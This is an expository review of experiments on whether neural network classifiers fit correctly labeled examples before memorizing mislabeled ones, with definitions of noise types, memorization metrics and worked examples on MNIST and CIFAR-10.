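# Do neural networks fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones? The experimental evidence

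## Label noise and how memorization is measured

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. For example, a photograph of a truck may be labeled "automobile", or a handwritten 4 labeled "9". Such errors are common. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites rates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets. A large neural network can reproduce all the labels in its training set, including the wrong ones. Early in training, however, it tends to predict the true classes, even for many mislabeled examples, and it usually learns the wrong labels later. Experiments test how general this order is and what breaks it.

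### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it to one of N classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and converting the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, so that the probabilities agree better with the labels.

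Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of disagreement between a network's prediction and the label. For a single example, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss is calculated from the given label, whether or not that label is correct. If an image of a truck is labeled "automobile", a network that confidently predicts "truck" has a large loss, and training pushes it towards the wrong answer.

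Computing the loss over all the data before every weight update is slow, so most training uses mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training set, and updates the weights after each one. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 60,000 images and batches of 256, an epoch takes 235 updates. Full-batch training computes each update from the whole training set, so it makes only one update per epoch.

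Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. Training accuracy is measured on the examples the network trains on, and test accuracy on a separate set. When labels can be wrong, "accuracy" is ambiguous, because a prediction can match the given label or the true class. Toner and Storkey (2024) illustrate this in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* with eight web search results for "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A classifier that identifies all eight images correctly scores 100% against the true classes and 50% against the given labels.

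Accuracy measures only a network's output. To find out what a layer inside the network encodes, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the trained network, record the layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) for many inputs, and train a simple linear classifier to predict some property, such as the true class, from those activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer encodes that property in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it to produce its own output.

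### Types of label noise

Researchers describe label noise by a transition probability, the chance that an example with a certain true class and a certain input ends up with a certain label:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\text{given label} = j \mid \text{true class} = i,\ \text{input} = x).$$

For a fixed input, these probabilities form an N-by-N table called the transition matrix. Each row gives the probability of each possible label for one true class, so it sums to one. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that the label is correct.

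Noise is class-conditional when the matrix is the same for every input, so that a clear picture of a cat and a blurred one run the same risk of mislabeling. Uniform noise is the simplest case. Each label is wrong with probability r, the noise rate, and the wrong labels spread evenly over the other N − 1 classes. With three classes and a noise rate of 30%, the matrix is:

| True class | Given label 1 | Given label 2 | Given label 3 |
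|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Pair-flip noise is also class-conditional, but all the wrong labels of a class go to one fixed other class. At the same noise rate:

| True class | Given label 1 | Given label 2 | Given label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

According to *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), pair-flip noise simulates annotators who confuse only very similar classes. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a variant on the image dataset CIFAR-10 that pairs classes by resemblance, mislabeling trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses.

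The two kinds of noise leave different amounts of evidence about the true class in the labels. *SIGUA* (2018) compares them for five classes. In its pair-flip example, 45% of the labels are wrong and the true label leads the most frequent wrong one by 10 percentage points. In its uniform example, 50% are wrong but the lead is 37.5 points. The pair-flip data are therefore harder despite the lower noise rate. Under pair-flip noise the true label loses its majority at a rate of 50%, whereas under uniform noise with ten classes it remains the most frequent label at any rate below 90%.

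Label noise is instance-dependent when the transition matrix changes with the input, as when ambiguous images are mislabelled more often than clear ones. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* simulates this noise by first drawing a separate flip probability for each image from a bell curve centred on the intended noise rate. It then multiplies the pixels by random weights, using a different set for each true class, to give every wrong class a score. Finally, it converts the scores into probabilities and draws the label. Two images of the same class can therefore differ both in how likely a wrong label is and in which wrong label is likely. Because the weights are random, the wrong labels don't necessarily go to the images a person would find confusing.

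Names for types of label noise vary between papers. Many authors call uniform noise "symmetric" and class-conditional noise that is not uniform "asymmetric". Toner and Storkey call any class-conditional noise "uniform". They also put the true classes in the columns of their noise matrices.

A more consequential difference hides in the noise rate itself. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out that the literature contains two recipes for uniform noise. Both select a fraction ρ of the examples and give them new labels. One recipe draws the new label from the N − 1 wrong classes, and then the noise rate is ρ. The other draws it from all N classes, including the true one. A selected example then keeps its correct label with probability 1/N, so that

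$$r = \rho \cdot \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

When 40% of labels are replaced by classes drawn uniformly at random, some replacements match the correct label, so only 36% of the labels are wrong with ten classes and 20% with two. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replacing labels by "a uniform random class". Judging by their formula, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) did the same in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, although they describe their main example as having 40% of its labels flipped.

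At ρ = 100%, labels drawn from all classes carry no information about the image, but labels drawn only from the wrong classes carry some, because each label rules out one class for its image, and a network can learn from that.

### Memorized fraction, retained fraction and chance level

Overall training accuracy mixes two groups that need separate treatment: the clean examples, whose labels are right, and the corrupted examples, whose labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues followed the corrupted images of CIFAR-10 through training and sorted them at each stage by the network's prediction, which could be the true class, the given wrong label or something else. The first two shares are the retained fraction R and the memorized fraction M. Write $y_i$ for the true class of example i, $\tilde{y}_i$ for its given label, $\hat{y}_i$ for the network's current prediction and C for the set of corrupted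 training examples. Then

$$M = \frac{\#\{i \in C : \hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}_i\}}{\#C}, \qquad R = \frac{\#\{i \in C : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}}{\#C}.$$

M and R need not add up to one, because a network can predict a third class.

A network can also hit a wrong label by accident. Suppose it confuses 4s with 9s. Some of the 4s that it takes for 9s will happen to carry the wrong label "9", and they will count towards M although the network has memorized nothing. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, therefore define a chance level. Let $m_y(k)$ be the share of all training examples of true class y that the network predicts as class k. Then

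$$M_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{\#C} \sum_{i \in C} m_{y_i}(\tilde{y}_i).$$

$M_{\text{chance}}$ is the value $M$ would have if the predictions did not depend on which examples were corrupted. The same paper also uses a corrected score, $(M - M_{\text{chance}})/(1 - M_{\text{chance}})$, which is zero at chance and one when the network reproduces every wrong label.

The correction matters much more under some kinds of noise than others. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed both quantities after a single epoch. Under uniform noise at rates up to 80%, the chance level was at most 0.021. Under pair-flip noise at 40%, it was 0.194 and M was 0.210. The network was mistaking many digits for the next one, whether or not their labels were wrong, so M without the correction would make it look as if the network had already memorized a fifth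 of the wrong labels.

The chance level is an average over a whole class, which is appropriate when the noise doesn't depend on the input. Under instance-dependent noise, a badly written 4 may be more likely than other 4s both to be mislabeled "9" and to be classified as a 9 by the network. M can then exceed its chance level even if the network hasn't memorized any individual labels.

All of these quantities require the true classes, because without them a researcher cannot tell which examples belong to C or whether a prediction is right. Most datasets with naturally occurring errors lack a full set of verified labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists Clothing1M, WebVision and Food-101N, all large collections of web images, as examples. Most experimenters therefore start with a dataset whose labels are trustworthy and deliberately corrupt a known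 portion of them. They usually use MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, or CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They keep the original labels, train the network on the altered ones and compare its predictions with both.

Artificial noise may not behave like the mistakes people make. The original labels are also imperfect. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that even MNIST contains annotation errors, so a few "clean" examples are mislabeled. These errors matter little when the deliberate noise rate is 20% or 40%.

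### A worked example

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. An experimenter gives 40 images in each class a wrong label, drawn uniformly at random from the other nine classes. This leaves 600 clean examples and 400 corrupted ones.

Suppose a network has learned only the true classes and predicts them correctly for all 1,000 images. Its accuracy is 100% against the true labels but 60% against the given labels, because the given labels are wrong for 400 of the images. M is 0 and R is 1. If a second network has fitted every given label, its accuracy is 100% against the given labels and 60% against the true ones. M is then 1 and R is 0.

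A third hypothetical network makes mistakes, as real networks do. It recognizes 90% of the images in both groups and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. It assigns 360 of the 400 corrupted images to their true class. About 4.4 of the other 40 match the given label by chance. M and its chance level are both 0.011.

| Network | Accuracy, given labels | Accuracy, true labels | M | R | Chance level of M |
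|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the true classes | 60% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same, with 10% errors | 54.4% | 90% | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| Has fitted every given label | 100% | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0.044 |

In the first case, the network has learned everything there is to learn about the true classes, yet its training accuracy is near 60%. A researcher who watched only that figure could conclude that the network fails on four images in ten. Real runs pass through such a state. Baygorrea and Gomes recorded 59.1% after five epochs on MNIST with 40% uniform noise.

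Toner and Storkey give the general relation between the two error rates under uniform noise. A correct prediction disagrees with the given label with probability r. An incorrect one agrees with it by accident with probability r/(N − 1). Adding up the cases gives

$$E_{\text{given}} = E_{\text{true}}\left(1 - \frac{N r}{N-1}\right) + r.$$

For a true error of 10%, the formula gives an error of 45.6% against the given labels, which matches the 54.4% accuracy in the table. The formula assumes that the network's predictions don't depend on which labels are wrong, and the network that has fitted every label violates this assumption. From its true error of 40%, the formula would predict an accuracy of about 38% against the given labels, but its actual accuracy on the training set is 100%.

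### The claim under test

In these terms, the claim is that the network first fits the clean examples while M stays near its chance level, and then M rises from low to high. Liu and colleagues call these the early-learning and memorization phases. Baygorrea and Gomes define the memorization phase as running from the first epoch after M's lowest point at which M is 0.1 or more to the first at which it is 0.9 or more. Fixed thresholds like these fail where the chance level is high. Under 40% pair-flip noise, M crossed 0.1 after 1.8 epochs on average, while the chance-corrected score crossed it after 6.9.

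If training continues long enough, the network may reach interpolation, meaning it fits essentially all the training labels. Baygorrea and Gomes set the threshold at 99.9% accuracy on the given labels. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level of corruption they tried. Interpolation is a stricter condition than a high M, but it describes only the end of training and doesn't show the order in which the network fitted the labels.

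A high R shows that what a network learned from the correct labels carries over to the mislabeled examples. Fitting the clean examples while M stays at chance does not show this, because the network could be assigning the corrupted examples to arbitrary third classes. The claim that networks fit correct labels first would fail if the network fitted both groups at the same pace. Halfway through such a run, it might match the given label on 60% of the clean examples and 60% of the corrupted ones. Its accuracy against the given labels would be 60%, the same as for the network that knows only the true classes, but M would be 0.6 instead of 0.

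## Networks trained on real labels compared with networks trained on random labels

In the earliest experiments, researchers trained one network on a dataset with its real labels and another on the same images with random labels, then compared the two runs. They did not follow corrupted examples within one training set.

### How completely and how fast networks fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and Alexnet, which scan an image with small filters. They also used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simpler networks in which each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. For ImageNet they used the larger Inception V3. They did not retune the training settings when they replaced the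 real labels with random ones. The table gives accuracies in percent for runs without regularization (added techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely).

| Network and dataset | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
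| MLP, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues found that random labels increased training time by only a "small constant factor". *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) puts this factor at about three. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the loss began to fall later with random labels than with real ones, but then fell quickly.

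Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, observed the same delay in other convolutional networks and called it a "hunting stage". Zhang and colleagues had expected a delay because large prediction errors would produce large weight updates at the start. Gu and Tresp instead recorded small gradients during the delay. They proposed that similar images with different labels produce opposing updates to the same weight, which partly cancel, whereas with real labels, similar images mostly change the weight in the same direction. This explanation is plausible, but Gu and Tresp measured gradients with respect to the pixels and assumed that the weight gradients follow the same pattern.

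*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives a mathematical account of why very wide networks fit real labels faster than random ones. It uses a matrix that measures how similar each pair of training inputs is to the network. Gradient descent fits the part of the labels that lies along the matrix's top eigenvectors fastest. Real labels lie largely along those eigenvectors, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, including those along which fitting is slow.

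Random labels slow some learners much more than others. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* reports how many epochs kernel machines, which classify an input by its weighted similarity to the training examples, needed to fit their training data perfectly. On MNIST, a Laplacian similarity function took 4 epochs with real labels and 7 with random ones, while a Gaussian function took 20 with real labels and 873 with random ones. Yet the two functions had very similar test accuracy, so a large slowdown does not show that a learner relies more on general patterns.

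Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in why networks generalize. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong retrospective, theorists had hoped to show that trained networks are simple in some measurable sense. A measure that depends only on the architecture and the training method has the same value whether the labels are real or random, so it cannot explain why the network trained on real labels reaches 86% accuracy on new images and the one trained on random labels reaches 10%.

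A network that can memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels could also reach 100% training accuracy on real data by memorizing every image separately, without learning what a truck looks like. This capacity doesn't determine whether a network trained on a mix of right and wrong labels memorizes the wrong ones early or late.

### Easy and hard examples after one epoch

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for differences between the training runs that Zhang and colleagues had found so similar. Krueger, Ballas and colleagues (2017) had presented a workshop version, *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*. The group defined memorization as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and used two kinds of noise, random labels on real images and random pixels in place of the images. Only the random labels resemble label noise, and two of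 the four tests described here rely on random pixels.

Arpit and colleagues tested whether some examples are easier to learn than others. If a network stores each example separately, none should be easier. If it learns patterns, it should first learn the examples that fit them, and these should be the same in every run. The researchers trained an MLP for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

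Some variation arises by luck alone. Suppose every example has the same 30% chance of being right in each run. The number of correct runs out of 100 then follows a binomial distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6,$$

so roughly 95% of examples would be right in 21 to 39 runs. Arpit and colleagues drew 1,000 points from such a distribution, using the average success rate on random pixels, and compared them with the measured error rates.

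The random-pixel results closely matched the binomial curve, as expected if all examples were equally difficult. On real data, which a poster by Krueger and colleagues identifies as CIFAR-10, the spread was far wider, with many examples classified correctly in nearly every run or almost none. With random labels on real images, the spread was much smaller than on real data but larger than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was using some patterns shared between examples. This could happen if a group of similar images had, by chance, more of one label than of the others. A network that gave the whole group that label would be right for the same images every time.

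Two later studies reached different conclusions about how far networks still learn examples in the same order when the labels are random. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, followed collections of networks throughout training. With real labels, at almost any epoch, either nearly all the networks in a collection classified a given image correctly or nearly all got it wrong. They then trained 100 networks on a small set of mammal photographs with shuffled labels. All the networks could fit these labels, but the number that matched a given image's shuffled label at a given epoch clustered around the average, much as it would if each network learned the images in its own order.

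Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and did find agreement, though it grew more slowly than with real labels. They divided the number of images that all five networks got right by the number that at least one got right, and compared the result with the smallest overlap that the networks' accuracies allow. This comparison is weak because even five independent networks with 90% accuracy would score 59%, above the smallest possible overlap of 50%. Pliushch and colleagues say that agreement also exceeded the level expected from independent networks. The two studies used different datasets, networks and measures, so together they show at most that any common order is much weaker under random labels than under real ones.

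### Sensitivity to single training examples

Arpit and colleagues next asked how much each example matters to what the network learns. They took an example x, let training run for t weight updates and computed how strongly the resulting loss would respond to small changes in the pixels of x:

$$g_x^t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss after t updates and the bars denote the sum of absolute values over all pixels. A change in x alters the update made from x, which alters the weights and therefore every later update. To capture this, they treated the whole sequence of updates as one long calculation and differentiated through it. The average over the updates is the loss sensitivity of x. The calculation is expensive, and they used a tiny network with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits.

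They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly sensitivity was spread across examples. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a single example accounts for everything. Real digits gave a high coefficient, because a few examples had high sensitivity and most had little. With random pixels, nearly every example had high sensitivity. The difference persisted when each of the 1,000 examples had its own class, so that the network had to tell them all apart.

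One would expect this result if real digits share patterns. A network learns much the same thing from each of a hundred ordinary 4s, so altering one changes little. With random pixels, no other training example can substitute for a missing one. The test therefore supports the claim that networks don't store ordinary examples one by one. It provides little evidence about wrong labels, because the comparison uses noise images, while a mislabeled photograph still has all the structure of a photograph.

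### Time to fit the whole training set

A network that stores examples separately needs more training for each one added, whereas a network that has learned a common rule needs little extra training for new examples that follow it. Arpit and colleagues therefore varied the size of the dataset, kept 4,096 hidden units per layer, and counted the epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Larger datasets always took more epochs, but the increase was much steeper when random pixels had replaced some of the images. They also varied the number of hidden units while keeping the dataset at 50,000 examples. Adding units shortened training, but it stopped helping at a smaller network size on real data, which suggests that real data need less capacity.

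Fitting time is a poor measure of memorization. Krueger and colleagues report that networks took longer to converge on random labels than on real data, but converged faster on random inputs than on real data, even though random inputs have no pattern to learn. Zhang and colleagues had also seen the loss fall sooner with random pixels than with random labels. They suggested that arbitrary labels are easier to fit to noise images because these lie farther apart than photographs of the same class.

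A recent repetition complicates the result for dataset size too. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained a convolutional network on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, counted the epochs to 95% training accuracy and described them by the curve

$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where n is the number of images. With a fixed batch size, a was 10.3 for real labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. Real labels were again the fastest. But the epochs needed *fell* as the dataset grew, even for random labels, from about 59 at 3,125 images to 36 at 50,000 on the fitted curve.

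Part of this fall comes from counting in epochs. An epoch had 29 updates on the smallest dataset and 463 on the largest, so the total number of updates still rose about tenfold. But when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, which kept the updates per epoch roughly constant, random labels still took fewer epochs on larger datasets. They ran each setting only once and did not identify the cause. Even so, a network that stored each image-label pair independently should not need to see each image fewer times when there are more unrelated pairs. The steep increase that Arpit and colleagues found for noise therefore does not occur with all arbitrary data.

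Measured times also depend on how accuracy is scored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) timed transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random labels. The measured times were two to fourteen times shorter when accuracy was scored after each epoch with dropout (which randomly disables units during training) switched off than when it was a running score with dropout on. A threefold difference between studies therefore means little unless they scored accuracy the same way.

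### The critical sample ratio

The remaining test concerns the complexity of the function that a network has learned. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one predicted class to each. A simple function has few boundaries between regions, so most images lie far from any of them. Arpit and colleagues call an image x a critical sample if some image $\hat{x}$ close to it receives a different prediction:

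$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) \neq \arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_\infty \le r.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's output for class i, and the condition on the right means that no pixel differs by more than r. The critical sample ratio is the number of critical samples divided by the number of images tested. Calculating it does not require the labels, because it depends only on whether the network's prediction changes.

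Nobody can check every image within distance r, so they searched step by step:

1. Start at x and compute how the network's output changes with each pixel.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of that gradient, and add a little random noise so that the search does not get stuck where the gradient is zero.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than r from its original value.
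4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise repeat, up to a set number of steps.

They set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change far too small for a person to see, and report that other values led to the same conclusions. Because the search can miss a nearby image that the network classifies differently, the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio.

On validation images, which the networks had not trained on, the ratio was much higher for convolutional networks trained on random pixels or random labels than for one trained on real CIFAR-10. It rose during training in all three conditions and then levelled off. Krueger and colleagues report that the ratio climbed very quickly with random pixels, and that it climbed later with random labels, to almost the same level.

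The late rise in the ratio is consistent with the idea that networks start with simple functions and move to complex ones when simple ones can't fit the labels. But it is limited evidence, because a low ratio early in a random-label run may mean only that the network has fitted almost nothing. A network that predicts "cat" for every image, for example, has a ratio of zero. The real-label run is more informative because the ratio stays comparatively low even though the network classifies most images correctly.

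### Shared structure under random labels

Arpit and colleagues also saw recognizable structure in the first-layer filters of a network trained on random labels, which supported their view that such training is not only memorization. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, worked out where that structure comes from. They trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images. In many settings it learned the new images faster than an untrained network did, whether their labels were real or random. This held even after they scaled the weights back to their original size, so a change in weight size alone does not explain the faster learning.

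They proved, for idealized inputs, that the first-layer weights come to vary along the same principal directions as the inputs, and found the same alignment on real images. In a small network, drawing new filters at random with the learned covariance recovered almost all of the gain in speed. The network thus carries over a statistical description of image patches, which it can learn whatever the labels are. With a different initial weight scale and number of random classes, however, the earlier training slowed the later training.

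*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers needed fewer presentations to memorize new random binary sequences after they had memorized others.

Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on one set of random labels. The networks agreed on the training images but made different, confident predictions on new images, so they had not learned a common rule for assigning labels. Networks trained on real labels disagreed much less.

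### Limits of comparing separate runs

Comparing separate runs on real and random labels doesn't show whether a network fits the correct labels first when one dataset contains both correct and wrong ones. Suppose a network needs 10 epochs to fit real labels and 30 to fit random ones. On a training set with 40% wrong labels, it might fit the clean examples by epoch 10 and the corrupted ones by epoch 30, or it might fit both groups at the same pace and finish around epoch 20. Both outcomes are compatible with the separate runs and with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that training slows steadily as the share of random labels rises.

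These training times don't directly predict how long a network takes to fit correct and wrong labels in the same dataset, because the two groups of examples affect each other. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks. At 40% uniform noise, 3,000 of them keep the right label, and whatever the network learns from those pushes its prediction for a truck mislabeled "automobile" towards "truck". In a fully random dataset, only about 500 trucks carry each label, so there is no such majority. The clean examples might therefore delay memorization of the wrong labels, but they might also speed it up by giving the network features that help it tell individual trucks apart.

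Time to 100% accuracy is also a weak guide to the order in which a network fits examples, because it depends on the last few examples fitted. A real dataset contains unusual images that a network fits late even though their labels are correct. A separate run on random labels does not show whether the network would fit a typical image of a truck with the wrong label before or after those unusual images. The slower fitting of random labels is a reason to expect M to rise late in training on a mixed dataset, but M has to be measured in that setting.

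## Following clean and corrupted examples through one training run

To find out which labels a network fits first, researchers train it on a mixture of correct and wrong labels and measure how well it fits each group throughout the run. The earliest experiments with such mixtures didn't measure the two groups separately, but their results suggested that networks fit one group before the other.

### Validation accuracy on mixed datasets

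Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. If they drew the new labels from all ten classes, as Zhang and colleagues had done, between 18% and 72% of the labels were wrong. They trained MLPs on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. During each run they tracked accuracy on the training set, measured against the given labels, and accuracy on validation images.

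Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the remaining labels. Both the peak and the final validation accuracy were lower with more noise. The critical sample ratio rose sharply as the networks began to fit the noise. This rise is better evidence than the same rise in a run on purely random labels, because in the mixed runs the ratio was still comparatively low when the network already classified new images well.

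If 40% of the training labels are wrong and validation accuracy peaks while training accuracy is still around 60%, the network has learned most of what generalizes to new images before memorizing much. But validation accuracy is only indirect evidence of how the network handles the corrupted images. It measures whether the network recognizes trucks in general, not what it predicts for a truck that it has seen labeled "automobile" in every epoch.

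### Splitting the predictions on corrupted examples

Liu and colleagues closed this gap by examining the corrupted examples directly. They trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network in which shortcuts carry the input of each block of layers directly to its output, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced. Their standard procedure for this dataset was to set aside 5,000 images for validation and train for 120 epochs in batches of 128. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.02 and dropped by a factor of 100 after epoch 40 and again after epoch 80.

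They plotted accuracy on the clean examples next to R, M and the share of other predictions on the corrupted ones. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, R rose first, because the network began by predicting the true class even for many of the corrupted examples. Later it switched to the wrong labels and eventually memorized them, so R fell as M rose.

This design is strong because it assigns wrong labels at random, so the two groups contain equally difficult images on average, and the same network learns both in the same updates. Any systematic difference between the groups must therefore come from the labels, which is not true of two separate runs on real and random labels. The design shows which group the network fits first, but not why. Because M and R are averages, they could also hide a minority of corrupted examples that follow a different course.

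A linear classifier also learned the true classes before memorizing the wrong labels, so this order does not require a deep network. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the linear classifier on 50 simulated points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, again replacing 40% of the labels, which left about ten wrong. The classifier could memorize the wrong labels because, with more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can separate the points under practically any labeling.

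Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same type of network and 20% uniform noise. They used the same three-way split and saw the same order, and by epoch 50 the network had memorized almost all the wrong labels. The replication was not exact, and their network was considerably less accurate. With ordinary training at 20% noise, it reached 72% to 74% test accuracy, depending on how they lowered the learning rate, whereas Liu and colleagues list 87%. Even with clean labels, it reached only 82% to 84%.

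The timing of epoch 50 means little outside that experiment, because one of the two schedules that Galatolo and colleagues used cut the learning rate after epoch 40, and such a cut can itself set off memorization. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) tracks M, which it calls the "memorization ratio", over 100 epochs. The network seemed to ignore the wrong labels until about epoch 20, started to memorize them between epochs 20 and 40, and then memorized them faster. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 75, the network memorized many more.

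### A worked case on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes kept the learning rate constant, which makes their runs easier to interpret. They repeated each run ten times and published the timings as numbers. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights on MNIST for 200 epochs, without dropout or a penalty on large weights. They used batches of 256 and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They corrupted the same fraction of labels in every class, choosing each replacement uniformly from the nine wrong classes, so the stated rates are the true noise rates. After every epoch they evaluated the network on all 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

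The table gives averages over the ten runs. Test accuracy refers to the true classes.

| Noise rate | R at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best | Final test accuracy | M reaches 10% (epoch) | M reaches 50% (epoch) | M reaches 90% (epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.986 | 109.1 | 0.985 | – | – | – |
| 20% | 0.963 | 0.973 | 5.6 | 0.855 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 0.957 | 0.965 | 4.9 | 0.659 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
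| 60% | 0.938 | 0.948 | 4.1 | 0.430 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 0.828 | 0.863 | 3.1 | 0.200 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

At 40% noise, the network classified 96.5% of the test images correctly around epoch 5. It also assigned 95.7% of the corrupted training images to their true class at that point, even though all of them had wrong labels in the training set. M passed 10% near epoch 12 and 50% near epoch 20. By epoch 200, M had reached 98% and test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%. With clean labels, 200 epochs of the same training barely lowered test accuracy, so the fall comes from the wrong labels rather than from long training itself.

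Across the ten runs, the standard deviation of the best and final test accuracy was at most 0.011 at each noise rate, far less than the differences between most rows of the table.

These figures also show how closely the network treated the two groups alike during the early-learning phase. Accuracy against the given labels combines the accuracy on clean examples with M, so the clean accuracy follows from the other two:

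$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{A_{\text{given}} - rM}{1 - r}.$$

At epoch 5 and 40% noise, $A_{\text{given}}$ was 0.591 and M was no higher than 0.03, so clean accuracy was between 0.965 and 0.985, while R was 0.957. If the predictions had not depended on which labels were wrong, clean accuracy and R would have differed only through chance differences between the groups. Clean accuracy was slightly higher, and the gap was wider at some other noise rates. At 20% noise, clean accuracy was at least 0.98 and R was 0.963. At 80% noise, clean accuracy was at least 0.88 and R was 0.828.

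By epoch 5, the labels of a few images had already begun to affect the network's predictions for those images. A correct label helps the network recognize an awkwardly written 4, and a wrong label pushes its prediction away from "4", though not yet all the way to the wrong label. M counts only predictions that match the wrong label. A low M early in training is therefore good evidence that the network hasn't memorized the wrong labels, but it doesn't show that those labels have had no effect.

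The final test accuracies were 0.855, 0.659, 0.430 and 0.200, close to the shares of correct labels in the training set, which were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. We would expect roughly this pattern if a network that had memorized its training set gave each new digit the label of one similar training image, right or wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes did not test this explanation, and the networks did somewhat better than it predicts when fewer labels were wrong.

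### What changes with the noise rate

Peak test accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points as noise rose from 20% to 60%, then by another 8.5 points between 60% and 80%. Even at 80% noise, the network briefly classified 86% of new digits correctly. It could do so because the true class was still the most common label for each kind of digit, with 20% of the labels against about 9% for each wrong class. The peak also came earlier as noise increased, moving from epoch 5.6 to epoch 3.1.

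The memorization phase lasted longer at 60% and 80% noise. M took about 33 epochs to rise from 10% to 90% at both 20% and 40% noise, 38 epochs at 60% and 62 epochs at 80%. The phase was only about twice as long at 80% noise as at 20%, although there were four times as many wrong labels to memorize. The rate of memorization varied with the noise level. As M rose from 10% to 90%, the network fitted on average about 290 additional wrong labels per epoch at 20% noise, 590 at 40%, 760 at 60% and 620 at 80%.

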